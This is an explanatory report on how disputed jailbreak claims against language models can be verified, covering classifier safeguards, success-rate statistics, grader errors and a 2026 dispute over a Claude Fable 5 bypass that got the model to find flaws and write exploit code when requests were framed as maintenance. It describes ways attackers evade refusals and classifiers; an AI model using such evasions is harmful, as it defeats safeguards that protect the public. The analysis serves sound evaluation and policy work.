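# Who can verify a disputed AI vulnerability: security agencies, civilian evaluators and their precedents

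## What it takes to verify a disputed AI vulnerability

Outside testers sometimes report that they can make an AI model do something its developer meant to prevent, and the developer answers that the finding is minor, already known or not real. Someone then has to establish the facts, but it is not obvious which state body could do so to the satisfaction of the tester, the developer and the public.

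A report of this kind is a vulnerability claim. Most vulnerability claims about AI concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models learn a good deal of chemistry, biology and computer security from their training text, so developers add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The attacker only has to find wording that the safeguards fail to catch, without breaking into the developer's computers or altering the model.

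### Safeguards and the ways past them

One common safeguard is trained refusal, in which the developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests. Refusal is a learned tendency in the same network that holds the dangerous knowledge, and unusual phrasing can sometimes draw that knowledge out without triggering a refusal. Developers of the strongest models therefore add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they flag as harmful.

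*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, redesigned its classifiers. An earlier version used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the model's answer. Attackers got past it by making the prompt and the answer each look harmless on their own. The replacement reads the answer together with the prompt, while the model is still writing. To save money, Anthropic screens all traffic with a cheap first stage, which passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive second stage. The final system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

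Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifier's threshold to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones slip through. It calls these probably harmless requests a safety margin. A prompt can therefore get past the classifier and yield only routine material, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them.

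Researchers draw the line between narrow and universal techniques at different points. Cunningham and colleagues count a technique as universal if it consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a field. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of seven models by the nonprofit FAR.AI, requires success on more than 75% of the requests in a field. A technique that works on 60% of requests is universal under the first rule but not the second, so two laboratories could report opposite findings about it without either making a mistake. Popular descriptions differ less than these thresholds. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a universal technique as a "reusable key" rather than a lucky one-off.

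It is seldom worth arguing about whether a model can be jailbroken at all. *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk by Xander Davies on testing at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body that tests frontier models), reported that every system tested had been jailbroken, although the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months for some models. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, and disputes are about whether a particular recipe works and how much it matters.

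### Four questions inside one dispute

A tester and a developer who seem to contradict each other are often answering different questions. There are four.

1. Does the bypass reproduce when someone else tries it?
2. Does it breach a safeguard that the developer meant to hold?
3. What capability gain does it give, that is, what can an attacker now do that other available tools did not already allow?
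4. What should the developer or the government do about it?

A developer who calls a finding "not real" is disputing whether it can be reproduced. A developer who calls it "minor" may mean that the prompt only reached the safety margin, or that any free model would have given the same answer. Either reply can be true even if the tester's report is completely accurate.

Evidence can settle the technical questions of reproduction, breach and capability gain once the parties have fixed the terms. For breach, the terms have to come from a record of what the developer intended to block, written before the report arrived. Otherwise the developer could redefine what it meant to block so that the finding falls outside it. To assess capability gain, the parties need an agreed list of the tools that count as already available.

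The choice of response is a policy decision because every option leaves someone worse off. Tightening a classifier blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic said that its fix for the bypass at issue in the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 flagged harmless coding requests more often. Withdrawing a model takes it away from everyone who used it properly, while leaving it in place exposes people who never agreed to the risk. A laboratory can estimate each of these effects, but measurement can't settle how much disruption to legitimate users is justified to stop an attacker. A body that has already decided whether to withdraw a model also has a reason to interpret the technical evidence in favor of its decision, which is an argument for answering the technical questions first and in writing.

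### Why a bypass works for one person and fails for another

With ordinary software, a tester can usually give the developer a file and a list of steps that reproduce the flaw. Flaws in language models are harder to reproduce because the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a full answer the next. The model draws each fragment of text from a list of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely fragments. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the probabilities vary between identical requests, because providers process many users' requests together and send successive ones to different chips.

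The model itself may also change. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 access points, run by ten providers, and compared the probabilities returned. They flagged 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Most of the 37 suspected changes, 34 in all, affected models whose weights anyone can download, so the large closed developers had few. OpenAI's 19 access points showed none and xAI's 14 showed one. The method works only where a provider discloses probabilities, and it would miss a change to a classifier outside the model. In a jailbreak dispute, the classifier is the part most likely to change, because retraining it is the obvious repair. After the repair, the tester's prompt fails for everyone, and an outsider cannot show that it once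 worked.

Accounts and settings differ too. Anthropic offered the same underlying model as Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards for chosen partners. Timm and colleagues note that a higher reasoning setting, which lets the model deliberate longer before answering, generally makes it harder to jailbreak. Providers also watch for attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) left commercial models out of its experiments partly because harmful queries kept getting accounts suspended, and partly because companies update or retire models without notice.

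A fair attempt to reproduce a disputed vulnerability requires the exact prompts, the versions of the model and every classifier around it, the account type, the settings, and all the outputs, including those from failed attempts. This information is split between the tester and the developer.

### Three successes in twenty, none in twenty

Suppose both sides do all that. The tester runs an attack 20 times and gets a harmful answer 3 times. The developer runs the same attack 20 times and gets none. The tester reports a 15% success rate, and the developer reports that the attack does not work.

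Twenty tries pin down a rate only loosely. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) sets out an exact way to measure how loosely, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which keeps every true rate that would not make the observed result improbable. For 3 successes in 20, the 95% interval runs from about 3% to about 38%. For none in 20, the upper limit is the rate θ at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

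(1 − θ)^20 = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

With a two-sided interval, which reserves half of that 5% for errors in the other direction, the limit is about 17%. Either way, the two results do not contradict each other, because the developer's result allows true rates well inside the tester's interval. If the true rate were 7%, for instance, a run of 20 would have no successes about 23% of the time and three or more about 16% of the time.

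The textbook shortcut of treating the error as a bell curve is badly misleading at this sample size. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods for small AI evaluations and recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no outcomes. At 20 tries, it is a little narrower than the exact interval and leads to the same conclusion here.

| Result | Exact (two-sided 95%) | Wilson | Bell-curve shortcut |
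|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 3% to 38% | 5% to 36% | −1% to 31% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% | 0% to 16% | 0% to 0% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% to 1.2% | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 0% |

A developer who used the shortcut after 20 failed tries would report a success rate of zero with no uncertainty. A run with no harmful output also doesn't show that harm is possible but rare. When *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applied exact intervals to such samples, the lower limit stayed at zero.

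*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates two uses of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. One is to prove that a bad behaviour is possible by producing an example, and the other is to measure how often it occurs. A tester who claims only that the behaviour can happen needs one authentic example, which the developer can't refute with any number of clean runs. A claim about frequency, such as that the behaviour happens 15% of the time, is much easier to dispute.

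Small rates still matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An attack that works on 1% of tries has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries and about a 95% chance in 300. A developer who stops after 20 tries would therefore miss it about four times out of five, while an attacker who keeps trying would almost certainly succeed. The developer would need about 300 tries without a success to put the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate at 1%.

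Experiments show that repeated attempts can expose failures that a single attempt can miss. NIST, the US standards institute, advises testing attacks over several attempts. In its tests on hijacked AI agents, repetition raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, according to a summary by Weights & Biases, a software company. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave an older open model 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, without using a jailbreak. For half of the requests, their stricter grader classified at least one answer as harmful.

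Published success rates often don't show k, the number of attempts made at each request. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a well-known comparison in which one attack scored 89% and the other 31%, but the first had 392 attempts at each request and the second had only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

The formula has limits, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts do not affect one another. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and one whose account is suspended after thirty tries will do worse.

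### Who decides what counts as a success

These calculations depend on being able to tell a success from a failure. To avoid reading thousands of answers, researchers use automatic graders, which are often language models.

The choice of grader can largely determine whether an attack appears to work. Nguyen and colleagues tested one attack, which relied on translation, against three open models. A grader that only looked for phrases of refusal scored it at 96.0%, while a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing scored it at 2.7%. The researchers also read 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help.

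Grading errors can also make an unsafe model look safe. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight graders the same responses and instructions. One grader labeled none of 900 responses as compliant, so it would have passed an unsafe model. It still agreed with the reference grader on 78% of items, so the agreement rate alone would not have exposed the fault, but counting how often it used each label would have.

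*A Coin Flip for Safety* checked automated graders against 6,642 human labels and found that they performed close to chance on the output of attacks. The sample was hard because people labelled only responses that an initial grader had flagged as harmful, which excluded the obvious refusals. But the hard cases are also the ones that get disputed. The study also found that several graders could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong, so adding more graders does not solve the problem.

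Timm and colleagues got much better results by building the grader with more care. Theirs combined three scores, for compliance, relevance and the presence of specific harmful content, and they compared it with 600 human labels. Where grader and human disagreed, the team relabelled the response blind, a form of blind verification, which means a second examination by someone who does not know the first examiner's conclusion. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. That is good enough to rank models when the differences are as wide as the ones they found. It is too coarse for a claim about a rare event, as a formula from Chouldechova and colleagues makes clear:

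expected observed rate = (true-positive rate × true success rate) + (false-positive rate × true failure rate).

If the true success rate is zero, a grader with a 2.3% false-positive rate will report about seven successes in 300 tries. A tester who relies on repeated tries to find a bypass that works 1% of the time must therefore have people read every flagged answer. People also make mistakes, as forensic science has found with its own examiners, but they can write down their reasons for others to challenge.

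An adjudicator has no settled standard to consult for these rules. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which accompanied a draft open for comment until March 2026, says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting results may misstate their uncertainty. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard testing. The industry also has not agreed on a scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

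### Measuring the capability gain

A bypass can reproduce perfectly, breach a safeguard and still give an attacker nothing new. Finding out takes a comparison.

The adjudicator would take the task the tester got the model to do, such as finding a software flaw, and define in advance what counts as completing it. It would then give the same task to the jailbroken model, to weaker public models, and to a person with ordinary tools such as a search engine or a standard security scanner. Each would get the same number of attempts, and the graders would not know which of them produced each answer. The capability gain is whatever the jailbroken model achieves beyond the best of the others. Anthropic relied on a test of this general kind in the Fable 5 dispute, reporting that weaker models could reproduce the testers' results.

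A null result applies only to the task tested, not necessarily to the technique. A responsible tester may well demonstrate a bypass on a harmless task, which weaker models can also do. To learn what the technique could unlock, the adjudicator has to try it on harder tasks, up to the limit of what the same model can do with its safeguards switched off, a version only the developer can supply.

A jailbreak may also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of difficult science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. They did not find this reassuring, because the difference between the attacks suggested that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less. Timm and colleagues cite later research in which the loss disappears as models become more capable. Their own tests did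 not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the leaderboard ranks how well safeguards hold but does not measure how much capability an attacker gains.

The most direct evidence comes from human uplift trials. As *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes them, one group works with a model, a control group works without it, and the difference in performance counts as the model's contribution. In a March 2026 trial, biosecurity tasks were given to novices with access to several leading models and to novices with only internet search. Such trials are slow. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which also measures gain against public models and other sources of information, recommends them only after a significant advance in capability. A government deciding within days whether to restrict a model will have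 to rely on the quicker comparison of tools. The answer will also soon be out of date, because each new public model raises the level that a jailbreak has to beat.

### Who might adjudicate, and how to judge them

An adjudicator is a body whose finding on a disputed claim others are expected to accept. Several kinds of state body might fill the role. A security agency, such as the US NSA or Britain's GCHQ, works in secret on intelligence or cyber defence. It knows a great deal about attacks and may have its own uses for an undisclosed flaw. A civilian evaluator tests AI models and sits outside the intelligence services. Examples are UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, housed in NIST. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post on CAISI's own blog, Hamin and Edelman count CAISI among the "independent evaluators".

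A regulator can order a company to produce evidence or withdraw a product, though it may need outside experts. An audit office reviews the work of other public bodies. It could establish whether the agency that attacked a model followed its own rules, but it would not attack the model itself. A court hears both sides and can compel disclosure, but it is slow and depends on expert witnesses.

Six criteria serve to compare them in the cases that follow.

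- Skill: the staff can carry out the attack, choose a sensible number of attempts, and tell a dangerous answer from one that merely sounds dangerous.
- Access: they can test the version in dispute, including its classifiers as they stood on the day of the report, and can run the model without safeguards for comparison.
- Independence: neither the body nor those who fund and direct it gain from a particular answer. A body that tests only by the developer's permission has something to lose by annoying the developer.
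- Openness: outsiders can see enough of the method and the data to check the reasoning. Full publication would hand the bypass to attackers, so some tiering is unavoidable. FAR.AI published a redacted report and offers the full one on request to governments, developers and established researchers.
- Fair procedure: tester and developer both see the evidence and can answer it before the finding comes out, and neither can veto it. FAR.AI showed its report to the developers beforehand for factual corrections.
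- Correction of mistakes: somebody other than the original examiners can reopen the finding, and the body keeps the prompts, outputs and version records that a second look would require.

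## The Claude Fable 5 dispute of June 2026

In June 2026, a dispute over a single jailbreak took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks. Amazon researchers reported that they could bypass the model's safeguards, and Anthropic said the finding was minor. The US Commerce Department restricted the model before either company had published its evidence.

### From release to shutdown

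Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. That day it also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair flaws in their own software.

Glasswing had already damaged the government's trust in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations that would receive an earlier Mythos model. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Citing the Washington Post, the article adds that one of these was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic told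 Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when the government asked.

Amazon belonged to Glasswing too. Its researchers tested Fable 5 within days of the release, found a bypass and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of every developer's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but does not name them.

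Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Politico and Reuters, places Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross in the discussions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly told officials that the problem was limited and specific. A source at Anthropic, however, said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

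*The Once and Future Fable 2*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, suggests that both accounts may be honest. Officials may have seen the earlier conversations as pleading and set the deadline only to force a decision, while Anthropic may have taken the deadline as the first real warning.

Commerce's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a specific company that it needs a licence. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The government treats giving a foreign national access to a model as an export, even within the United States, so the requirement also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users'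 nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. President Trump had approved the government's decision, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

### The negotiations

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. Axios' *They screwed us* listed planned meetings with the Commerce Department, the CIA and the White House science adviser. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended by Tuesday with the controls still in place.

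Outside pressure grew during the week. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a June 18 letter to Lutnick published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, called the order an apparently significant new use of export control powers. The same day, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks.

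On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### What the Amazon researchers showed

Fable 5 refused when Amazon's researchers asked it directly to find flaws in code, but it did so when they presented the work as ordinary maintenance. The fullest outside description of their report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the vulnerability-management company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They gave the code to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another Claude model. Then, through several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that tested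 whether a repair worked.

This design makes grading easy because the researchers already know where the flaws are. The planted flaws also guard against a model merely recalling a published flaw from its training text. But neither kind of material shows much about the skill that had made Mythos alarming, finding serious flaws that human experts had missed for decades in widely used software.

The scripts were the most sensitive part because a script that tests a repair has to trigger the flaw, so an attacker can use it as a starting point. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, told Axios that this ability to produce a "proof of concept" seemed to have alarmed the White House. He adds in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn such a proof into a fully autonomous chain of attacks. He also said that nobody could give Fable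 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have it find every security bug, and that Amazon was not claiming this was possible.

Anthropic's first public account, the June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), described a demonstration that identified a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It did not mention that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, which Anthropic added in a June 30 post. The later post still presents the code as harmless, but anyone relying on the first statement would have missed the result that mattered most to the other side.

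### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the administration's lead official on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he argued that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, that only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos, and that a trusted partner had now bypassed those safeguards. He found it hard to see how a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could be anything but serious. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that it acted reluctantly after Amodei declined.

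Other officials focused more on Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company initially took the position that "this is not a real issue", and that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the bypass or paused access. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release, but a source close to the company told Axios only that the government had received several notices and had not objected.

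One reasonable argument for a pause doesn't depend on anybody's attitude. Amazon had demonstrated the technique on modest tasks, and nobody could be sure within a day whether it would also work on dangerous ones. If it did, an attacker could do harm that no later patch would undo, whereas Anthropic could switch a paused model back on. This argument justifies a short pause while someone tests the technique on harder tasks. It does not support Sacks's stronger claim that the bypass had opened up Mythos's capabilities, and no published evidence shows that it had.

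Officials may also have had a reason to act that no test of the jailbreak could address. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Fortune (2026), citing the same outlet, instead described a suspicion that the group had used the jailbreak Amazon found. The difference matters because a group that got into Mythos through a careless partner would not have needed a jailbreak, and better safeguards on Fable 5 would not have stopped it. Anthropic told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak.

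### The objections

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter did not explain the national security concern. It had to work out which report the government was relying on. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". It warned that if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no developer could release anything.

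Moussouris argued that the capability was too useful to remove. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and she thought blocking this would only weaken the model for them. She compared the order to the 2013 export controls on "intrusion software", whose wording accidentally covered routine work such as reporting vulnerabilities. She had served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating those controls.

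On June 14, a group led by Stamos published an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" according to SC Media. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that it had more than 40 signatories that evening and nearly 150 two days later. The signatories asked the government to lift the controls and to commit to "an open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risks (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). They also argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

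The letter is better evidence of what security professionals wanted than of what the bypass could do. Moussouris, who signed it, wrote that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report and that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had. Anthropic also contradicted one of the signatories' arguments in its June 30 post, saying that its Mythos 5 model finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. The stronger objection to the order, which both Anthropic and Stamos made, is that the bypass did not reach those abilities.

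### Who examined the claim

Five parties looked at the bypass or at the safeguards around it.

| Examiner | When | Access | How the result reached the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers | June 9 to 11 | Fable 5, Mythos and Opus | Descriptions by Anthropic and Moussouris |
| NSA | June 11 or 12, by press accounts | Amazon's findings; nothing reported about access to the models | Press reports |
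| Anthropic | From June 12 at the latest | Amazon's report, all its own models and safeguards, rival models | Its posts of June 12 and June 30 |
| Moussouris | By June 14 | Amazon's report | Her blog and interviews |
| CAISI | By June 30 | The old and new safeguards | Anthropic's June 30 post |

Amazon has conflicting interests. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of the company's cloud computing, so it loses money when an Anthropic model becomes unavailable. But it also develops competing models. These interests alone don't show whether Amazon had a reason to exaggerate. It is also unclear why Amazon ran the tests. Fortune cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If so, the government at least informally commissioned the evidence it later judged.

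The NSA is the only security agency among the five. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House asked it to audit Amazon's findings, and it concluded that users could remove the guardrails. Bracy, summarising Politico, writes that officials felt they had "proof" and that Amodei's arguments did not persuade them. It is unclear from these accounts whether NSA staff ran the attack themselves or only read Amazon's report, how many attempts they made, or how they decided what counted as success. The agency would have had about a day between Jassy's call and the order. If the Washington Post's report is right, the agency had also been asking for export controls before the bypass existed, so its review tended to confirm a policy it already favored. That is a reason to want a second examiner, but it doesn't show that the NSA's technical finding was wrong.

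Anthropic had the best access. It could run the bypass against the exact version in dispute and against the same model with fewer safeguards, which no outsider could do without its help. It also had the most obvious interest in the outcome, because it had filed to list its shares after raising money at a valuation of $965 billion, and the order had taken its newest product away from every customer.

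Moussouris was independent of the government's decision but not neutral. Anthropic chose her and supplied the report, though she told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the company was not paying her. She has long opposed broad export controls on security tools, and her company helps organisations manage vulnerabilities. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, whose order she was criticising. Her published account describes reading a document and does not mention tests of her own, so it is good evidence of what Amazon did but can't confirm that the results reproduce. The administration did not accept her as neutral. Axios reported that officials regarded the expert Anthropic had brought in as a "radical Democrat", and Kahn (2026), in a *Fortune* article on the bypass, identifies her as that expert.

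CAISI comes closest to a civilian evaluator in this case. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also issued the order through its export control office, so Lutnick was in charge of both the evaluator and one of the parties. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the repair and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". CAISI's praise for the old safeguards is more credible because it weakens its own department's case for the order. But the praise appeared on the day the department was withdrawing the controls and had its own reasons to reassure people. Anthropic's post does not include CAISI's methods, its success rates or any reservations.

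All five had a stake in the result or depended on someone who did. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bracy that the field needed independent testing rather than companies' blog posts about their own tests.

### Whether the bypass worked and what it breached

Reproduction was the least contentious of the four questions. Anthropic never denied that the technique worked. It reviewed a demonstration, tested other models on the same tasks and trained a classifier to block the technique. The published accounts do not give the bypass's success rate or the number of attempts by Amazon, Anthropic or the NSA.

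It is harder to determine whether the technique breached a safeguard, and Anthropic's answer changed. Axios reported that company officials said during the June 12 calls that the bypass did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By June 30, Anthropic described a "reported bypass" that had reached one behaviour the classifiers normally block, but it placed that behaviour in its safety margin, where the blocked requests are probably harmless. Moussouris rejected the word "bypass", arguing that the model was doing useful defensive work.

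It was a jailbreak under the definition used here, because Fable 5 refused a task and then did it when the researchers rephrased the request. Moussouris's point is about whether the safeguard should have covered that task, which is a separate question of design, since a safeguard that is too broad can still fail.

It was also a minor jailbreak if Anthropic had placed the task in the safety margin beforehand. Anthropic warned in its launch post that narrow jailbreaks would exist, and repeated the warning in its June 12 statement. But it did not publish the diagram that sorts jailbreaks into minor, narrow harmful and universal ones until June 30, when it already had good reason to want this one in the mildest category. An internal policy dated before June 9, listing the tasks the classifier was meant to block and why, would show whether the task was in the margin from the start. CAISI or another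 evaluator could inspect the policy without publishing it.

### Anthropic's comparison with weaker models

Only Anthropic has published test results on capability gain. In its June 30 post, the company reported that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It named Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

It then tested whether other models could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. All of them could, and Anthropic named eight:

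- Claude Haiku 4.5
- Claude Sonnet 4.6
- Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8
- GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7

Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos and had given access only to routine defensive work.

If the results are accurate, they are strong evidence that an attacker did not need Fable 5 to produce the exploit in Amazon's report. The models that reproduced it include a small, cheap one and a Chinese one that US export controls don't cover. The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Anthropic wrote that "every model we tested" reproduced the exploit, but only that "many" found the same vulnerabilities. Some of the weaker models may therefore have missed some flaws, and finding a flaw is often the harder part.

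The post also omits details that an adjudicator would need: the number of vulnerabilities, the number of attempts allowed to each model, the grading method, and whether the weaker models had a hint about where to look in the code. A hint can make the task much easier. The number of attempts matters too. Suppose Fable 5 found a flaw in nine tries out of ten and a weaker model found it in one out of fifty. Both "could" find it, but the weaker model's user would need about fifty attempts on average and would have to recognise the right answer among many wrong ones.

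Amazon may already have data that could confirm or contradict part of Anthropic's comparison, because Moussouris's description implies that it ran Opus on the same material. She does not report how the models compared. The open letter's signatories also said that GPT-5.5, Kimi 2.7 and several Claude models could do the same work, but they based this on general experience with those models.

The comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic could also have tested the technique on the work it most wants to block, such as building a chain of exploits, but its posts report no such result. It said nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 despite thousands of hours of pre-launch attacks by its own teams, the US government, UK AISI and private testers. That is reassuring about Fable 5 in general, but it doesn't show what this technique could unlock.

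The government's reported evidence did not address capability gain. If eWeek is right, the NSA established that users could get past the guardrails, which concerns reproduction and breach. Anthropic replied that the capabilities behind the guardrails were available elsewhere. Both could be correct. One official did make an argument about capability, telling Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. But that argument compares whole models, and the dispute was about how much of Mythos's capability a user could reach through this bypass.

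### The repair and the end of the controls

On June 12, Commerce decided what to do while the capability gain was still in dispute. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials then insisted that Anthropic build guardrails for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts replied that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that no technical fix exists. Anthropic made the same point and added that universal jailbreaks of its models would probably be found eventually. The evidence favors the experts, since UK AISI had already reported jailbreaking every system it tested. An evaluator could measure how much effort a bypass takes or how quickly a developer fixes it, but could not certify through testing that no bypass exists.

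The government eventually accepted much less. Anthropic worked with officials to train a new classifier and reported that it blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases. The company said the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but too little to help an attacker.

The 99% figure is hard to assess without knowing how many cases were tested. About 300 blocked attempts in a row would support it, but 20 would not. Attackers can also keep trying. If 0.5% of attempts got through, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success, though Anthropic's monitoring might stop them first. The figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and a new variation could succeed more often.

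The fix also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no rate. Moussouris had predicted in June that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed and that trying would hurt defenders. Her claim that it could not be fixed looks too strong, at least for this one technique. In July she claimed to have been right about the harm to defenders, in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She also argued that other US developers would now adopt oversensitive safeguards to avoid similar orders.

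When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's own tests could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the same exploit. If those tests were sound, the repair does little to stop an attacker who wants only what Amazon demonstrated. It would matter more if the technique could have unlocked stronger capabilities, which the published tests do not rule out.

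Commerce also did not publicly tie the end of the controls to a finding about the jailbreak. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, which cites an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. In export control, diversion means goods or technology reaching unauthorized recipients. The original order seems to have been based on diversion too. Heal Security, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the order invoked a rule about the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A jailbreak can contribute to that risk, but so can a badly chosen Glasswing partner, and the department could reach a conclusion about diversion without deciding whether Amazon or Anthropic was right.

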